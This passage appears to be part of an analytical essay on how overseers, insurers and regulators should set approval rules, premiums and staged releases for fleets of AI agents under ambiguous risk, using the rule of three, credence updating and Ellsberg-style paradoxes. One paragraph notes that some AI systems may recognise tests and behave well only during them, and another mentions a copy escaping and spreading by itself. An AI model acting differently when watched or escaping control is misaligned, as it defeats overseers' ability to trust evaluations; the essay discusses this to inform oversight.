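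A ceiling on the probability of failure makes it clear again which choice is cautious. If the failure is a leak of medical records and the ceiling is 1 in 200, an overseer whose average estimate exceeds that must require approval before she considers any benefits. Sunstein cites experiments in which most people chose a similar principle for sharing out income, preferring the highest average provided that nobody fell below a minimum.

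The ceiling has a cost, however. Averaged over the models, approval now costs $2 million plus $7.2 million of forgone benefits, so the overseer is treating a $100 million leak as being as bad as about $750 million of small losses. That may be right for an irreversible harm to outsiders, but she should have to defend the figure. A ceiling is also less useful if the agents' work saves lives, because delaying it would also cause irreversible harm. She would need to set ceilings on both the deaths the agents might cause and the deaths delay might cause, and she might find that no option meets them all.

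Before accepting that choice, the overseer should look for a better safeguard. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to treating AI as having a fixed chance of disaster, since the risk depends on how people build and govern it. The fleet's dilemma came partly from requiring approval for every consequential action. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would cost the firm $0.4 million, forgo $1 million of benefits if the low model is right, and prevent 80% of failures under every model.

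The average loss falls from $1.36 million to $1.27 million, and the worst case falls from $10 million to $2.4 million. An overseer using averaging, minimax regret or the worst-case rule would choose this narrower safeguard, however they count the benefits. The averaged probability of a leak is 0.27%, below the ceiling. Under the high model the probability is still 2%, so an overseer who applies the ceiling to the worst model would have to keep the agents away from the medical records altogether.

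## Revising premiums and limits as evidence arrives

An overseer who has kept the agents away from the medical records may reconsider once the fleet has run for several years without a serious failure. An insurer faces a similar decision at every renewal, since customers with clean records expect to pay less. Both need to know how strongly a clean record indicates that the risk is low.

### What a run without failures proves

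If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the largest p for which that chance is at least 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Drug researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a suspected side effect has not appeared in any trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

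| Upper bound on the failure rate | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 200 (the ceiling for a leak of medical records) | 600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million |

A trial can be one action or one fleet-year. If each action is a trial, a fleet that takes 1,000 consequential actions a day completes 3,000 trials in three days and 3 million in just over eight years. But if the overseer wants a bound on failures per fleet-year, a thousand fleets would need 3,000 years without a failure to show a rate below 1 in a million. A single failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 would then take about 4,700 trials.

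Ten years without a failure put an upper bound of about 26% on the annual failure rate (the shortcut 3/n is slightly too high for so few trials). This bound is not an estimate of the rate, and it does not exclude even the fleet's high model. An insurer that treated it as the probability of failure would charge $26 million to cover a fleet that may have a 0.1% chance of failing.

When a study reports zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed for how long. Both questions apply to agents. If the monitoring software catches only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. If a corrupted database takes six months to cause visible damage, a three-month trial provides almost no evidence about it, however many agents take part.

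### Ten clean years for the fleet

The rule of three does not use the overseer's prior beliefs. To include them, she updates her credences in the low, middle and high models. After ten clean years, these move from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.66, 0.30 and 0.04. The table shows the expected loss without the safeguard under three rules. The worst-case rule here drops any model that falls below a plausibility cutoff of 0.05.

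| Clean years | Credence in the high model | Averaging | Smooth rule, theta 0.3 | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | $1.36 million | $3.70 million | $10 million |
| 7 | 0.052 | $0.89 million | $2.50 million | $10 million |
| 8 | 0.047 | $0.84 million | $2.35 million | $1 million |
| 10 | 0.039 | $0.75 million | $2.08 million | $1 million |

Under averaging and the smooth rule, each clean year lowers the loss figure a little. Under the worst-case rule, the figure stays the same for seven clean years, then falls by nine-tenths after the eighth. The most the overseer would pay for human approval then falls from $9 million to $0.9 million, so she stops requiring approval. Under the smooth rule, she stops requiring it after the tenth year.

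A single year decided the outcome, and that year had a 90% chance of passing without a failure even if the high model is right. The firm also knows the date in advance, so if something ambiguous happens in the eighth year, its managers have a strong reason to call it minor or keep quiet about it. With a cutoff this high, the guarantee Bengio and colleagues proved is also nearly useless, because it allows at least an even chance of dropping the high model when that model is true.

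An overseer can keep the rule and soften the jump by removing human approval in stages, starting with the actions that are easiest to reverse, and by having someone other than the firm decide what counts as a failure. She should also keep updating her credence in the model she has dropped. If the fleet fails in its eleventh year, that credence rises from 0.04 to 0.51, and the worst case returns to $10 million.

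Averaging does not prevent sudden changes in an insurer's premium either. If the insurer covers only this fleet, its premium drops from about $10.5 million to $0.49 million after the twenty-first clean year, when the averaged probability falls below the 1-in-200 limit. An overseer who applies her 0.5% ceiling to the average would stop requiring approval in the same year.

More fleets would shorten the wait if their failures were independent. One clean year across 100 such fleets would cut the credence in the high model from 0.1 to about four in a million. If the fleets shared one AI system and all failed together or not at all, the same year would cut it only to 0.091.

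### Why the record may not carry over

These calculations assume that next year's agents resemble last year's, but agents often change within a policy year. Insurers usually offer limited cover for a new risk and expand it as claims data accumulate. Trout and colleagues doubt that this approach can work for agents because they change so quickly. They also find that reliability has improved more slowly than capability. A new version may therefore attempt work in which a mistake costs more, and insurers cannot use a clean record to estimate the size of a failure that has not happened.

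The overseer can allow for change by giving old evidence less weight. Suppose she counts the latest year in full, the year before as half a year, the one before that as a quarter, and so on. The total never exceeds two years, so however long the clean run lasts, her credence in the high model stays above 0.083 and the averaged loss stays at about $1.2 million or more. With a cutoff of 0.05, the worst-case overseer would never drop the high model. Halving is an arbitrary choice, but giving ten old years full weight is also a choice, and probably a worse one for agents that change every few months.

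Placing a million orders without a serious error does not show that a fleet of AI agents can safely approve refunds. The overseer can therefore keep a separate record for each class of action, starting from zero for each class the firm adds. Under this rule, though, a firm that keeps changing its agents' jobs would never earn a looser limit.

Rare common causes are harder to deal with because they may not show up even in a large record. If 1,000 fleets run for ten years without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% a year. But suppose the main danger is a faulty update that strikes every fleet at once, with a 2% chance each year. There would be an 82% chance of seeing no such update in ten years. For this danger the record contains ten observations, not 10,000, so the upper bound is 26% a year.

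Tests are also weaker evidence if the system recognises them, and some AI systems show signs of doing so. If a system recognises 90% of its tests and behaves well in those, 3,000 clean tests count as only 300, and the upper bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If it recognises all of them, a dangerous system and a safe one produce the same results, and the overseer should not change her credences. She needs to estimate how often the system recognises a test before she can use the count of clean tests. Records from ordinary use are less vulnerable to this problem, but they exist only after somebody has allowed that use.

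### When good evidence upsets the plan

A cautious rule can also mishandle evidence that carries over perfectly. Suppose again that exactly one of two AI systems, X and Y, has a defect that raises a fleet's chance of failure from 0.1% to 10%. The overseer thinks the chance that X is the defective one is between 10% and 90%. A firm tosses a fair coin to decide which system to run. Until she hears the result, the chance that the firm has the defective system is exactly one half, so the fleet's chance of failure is 5.05%. Once she learns which system the firm runs, the chance of failure could be anything from 1.09% to 9.01%, whether the system is X or Y.

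The range of probabilities widens whatever the news turns out to be, which decision theorists call dilation. Dilation can reverse a decision. Suppose the safeguard costs $6 million. Before the overseer knows which system the firm runs, the expected loss is $5.05 million without the safeguard and about $6.5 million with it, so she plans not to require it. After she hears either "X" or "Y", the worst case is $9.01 million without the safeguard and $6.9 million with it, so she requires it. She can foresee this change of mind, which by her earlier estimate adds almost $1.5 million to the expected loss, so she would pay up to that amount to avoid learning which system the firm runs.

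Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that consequences like these discredit ambiguity aversion. They call a choice rational if the person would not regret it after someone explained its implications, and they think the choices of Ellsberg's bettors fail this test. They object to every rule that treats those choices as rational and gives up the sure-thing principle to allow for them, including the smooth rule and the worst-case rule. They set minimax regret aside.

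The main example is a small decision tree that also uses Ellsberg's urn of 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. If the ball drawn is yellow, the bettor wins $100 and the game ends. Otherwise, she learns that it is not yellow and then bets on red or black, again for $100. The table gives the worst expected value of each plan.

| Plan if the ball is not yellow | Colours that win | Worst value before the draw | Worst value after learning "not yellow" |
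|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | Red, yellow | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| Bet on black | Black, yellow | $66.67 | $0 |

Before the draw, she plans to bet on black, because black and yellow together make up exactly 60 balls. Once she learns that the ball is not yellow, she can no longer rely on that total. There may be no black balls, so in the worst case a bet on black is worth nothing. The chance of red, which was exactly one third, is now between one third and 1, so she switches to red.

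Al-Najjar and Weinstein then consider how she might cope. If she doesn't foresee the switch, she can lose money for nothing. Offered a free ticket that pays on red or yellow, she would rather pay $1 to enter the game, intending to bet on black. She then switches to red and ends up with the equivalent of the free ticket, minus a dollar. If she foresees the switch, she would pay up to $33.33 to bet on black without first learning whether the ball is yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find this especially odd in a theory meant to describe people who lack reliable information.

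She could instead force herself to follow the original plan, but then money she has already spent affects her choice. Suppose the prize on yellow is an extra she must buy in advance. At $30 she buys it and plans to bet on black, which is worth $36.67 at worst. At $40 she does not buy it and plans to bet on red, which is worth $33.33. If the ball is not yellow, she faces the same two bets with the same information in both cases, yet she bets on black only if she has paid for a prize she can no longer win. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed an updating rule that keeps her to her plan by discarding whichever models would lead her to abandon it. Here she would have to rule out every urn with fewer than 15 black balls, only because she had spent the $30.

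### Replies to the critique

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, accepts the examples but disagrees with the conclusion drawn from them. A theory of choice over time can have any two of three features: it allows every attitude to ambiguity, it makes each choice depend only on what may still happen, and it guarantees that people carry out their plans. Expected utility has the last two because it restricts attitudes to ambiguity. Siniscalchi sees no standard of rationality that determines which feature to give up, and regards Al-Najjar and Weinstein's embarrassment as a matter of their own taste in theories.

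Siniscalchi favours consistent planning, which gives up the guarantee. The bettor predicts what she will want later and chooses the best plan that she will actually follow. She still avoids the news in the urn example, but Siniscalchi denies that she dislikes information. She wants to commit herself in advance, and staying ignorant is one way to do it.

A modified game separates the two motives. One ticket pays $100 on red or yellow, and another pays $100 on black alone. Without any news, the first is worth $33.33 at worst and the second nothing. If she will hear whether the ball is yellow and can bind herself in advance, she commits to the first ticket for a yellow ball and the second otherwise. She then wins on black or yellow, which is worth $66.67, twice what she could guarantee without the news. If she couldn't bind herself, she would take the first ticket whatever she heard, so the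 news would be worth nothing to her.

Another reply is to restrict the set of models. In the recursive approach of Epstein and Martin Schneider, which Siniscalchi calls the most popular in applications, the decision-maker works backwards from her last choice, using the worst case at each step. She never reverses her plans if her set of models is "rectangular", meaning that combining one model's probability of the news with another's probabilities after the news always gives a model already in the set.

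The urn fails this condition. If there are no black balls, the chance that the ball is not yellow is one third. If there are no yellow balls, a ball that is not yellow has a one-third chance of being red. Multiplying these gives red a probability of one ninth, or 10 balls, although everyone knows there are 30. If she added all such combinations to her set, one of them would make every ball red, so the plan to bet on black would be worth nothing from the start. She would plan to bet on red and never change her mind, but she would no longer prefer the known odds of black and yellow, the preference the theory was meant to explain. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory should give guidance for whatever information people receive, not only for the kinds that raise no problems.

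For the fleet, a rectangular set would have to include histories in which the low model is right one year and the high model is right the next. This suits agents that change with each update, but the overseer then learns nothing from clean years about the following year unless she has decided how to narrow the set. She could write down in advance which models will count after each possible record, then work backwards.

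Siniscalchi's reply is more persuasive for a regulator than for a lone bettor, because a regulator has ways to commit. It can publish a schedule stating what record would loosen a limit and what event would tighten it, and a law can make that schedule hard to abandon. But commitment handles surprises poorly, since the schedule covers only the evidence somebody thought of. An overseer should also have to receive free information, such as test results, whatever her rule implies, because other people bear the losses and may want the facts. If a rule would have her pay not to know which AI system a firm runs, she should average over X and Y for that decision.

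Al-Najjar and Weinstein also offer a different explanation of Ellsberg's choices. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet usually knows something about the odds or can change them, so wariness is a sensible habit. People then carry the habit into experiments where nobody can tamper with the urn. This explanation fits insurance quite well, because a firm knows more about its own agents than the insurer does. An insurer that charges extra for this reason is responding to the firm's better information, not to ambiguity itself. It should lower the charge when it gets access to the firm's logs, even if experts still disagree about AI agents in general.

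Neither side's theory describes how everyone behaves. *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* reports an experiment in which the data ruled out standard Bayesian updating for more than half of the participants. It sorts those who departed from expected utility into people who stuck to their plans, people who failed to foresee their own reversals, and people who anticipated their reversals and planned accordingly.

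### Releasing to a few users first

The overseer can also create evidence by letting a few firms use the agents before everyone else. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies when this is the best policy. In the model, a developer can release an AI system to some or all of the population in the first period. A larger trial is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is, and the results are public. In the second period, the regulator either approves the system for everyone or withdraws it.

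The model assumes that harm to society grows in proportion to the number of users and that withdrawing the product ends the harm. It also assumes that developers are at least as optimistic as the regulator, who cannot observe how optimistic they are. Harm in the trial period is assumed to equal the long-run harm plus an error that averages zero, so a trial may mislead but is not biased towards good news. The analysis judges every outcome by the regulator's beliefs, so if the developer turns out to be right, the policy will have delayed a good product.

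The best policy is then to approve the system at once if the regulator's expected harm is below the benefit, and otherwise to cap the first release and decide on wider release after seeing the results. Suppose 1,000 firms want identical fleets, each worth $1.2 million a year in benefits. The expected loss per fleet, averaged across the models, is $1.36 million a year, so releasing all of them would cost society an expected $160 million a year. A one-year trial with 100 firms would cost an expected $16 million. If the trial shows which model is right, the regulator can release all the fleets in the second year under the low or middle model and withdraw them under the high one. The expected gain in that year is $720 million.

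A tax would not achieve the same result. If the regulator charged developers for damage after it happened, a developer who believed the low model would expect to pay $0.1 million per fleet and would release all 1,000 immediately. A tax set in advance could correct for this optimism, but only if the regulator knew how optimistic developers were, and developers could lower their bill by pretending to be pessimistic. A cap avoids this problem because an optimistic developer will always release as much as the cap allows. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability may work better where developers know much more about the risks than regulators do and the two sides mostly agree.

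Limited releases already exist. More than 50 financial regulators have followed Britain in letting firms try new products on a small number of customers. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the first release of Claude Mythos, a restriction that Guerreiro and colleagues treat as an example of what their model predicts.

Their regulator averages over possible outcomes. One that followed the worst-case rule would forbid the trial. Under the high model, the trial loses $880 million and gains nothing, since the regulator withdraws the fleets afterwards, while a ban from the start loses nothing. But without a trial, there may never be enough evidence to drop the high model. Minimax regret allows the trial because its largest shortfall over the two years is $990 million, from holding back 900 useful fleets for a year, compared with $2.2 billion for a ban and $8.8 billion for full release in the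 first year.

A regulator can't use two-stage approval if nobody can withdraw the system, for example after a developer has published the files needed to run it. Guerreiro and colleagues show that the regulator can then only approve or forbid the system, depending on whether the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. She would have to forbid the fleets and give up the chance of the $720 million. A trial also reveals little about problems that appear only at scale, such as agents from thousands of firms reacting to one another.

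The assumption that harm grows in proportion to the number of users matters most for catastrophes. The model allows enormous losses, but a trial with 1% of the users causes only 1% of the damage, so a small enough trial is always tolerable. That conclusion fails if one copy of the system could help somebody release a pathogen, or could escape and spread by itself. When every copy has the same defect, a trial with one firm may be nearly as dangerous as a trial with 100. The fleets' trial has a net expected value of $704 million, so if it could also cause a $1 trillion catastrophe, a chance of about 1 in 1,400 would cancel the gain. The regulator would have to establish before the trial that the chance is lower than that, and doing so from the record of earlier trials would take more than 4,000 independent runs without a catastrophe.
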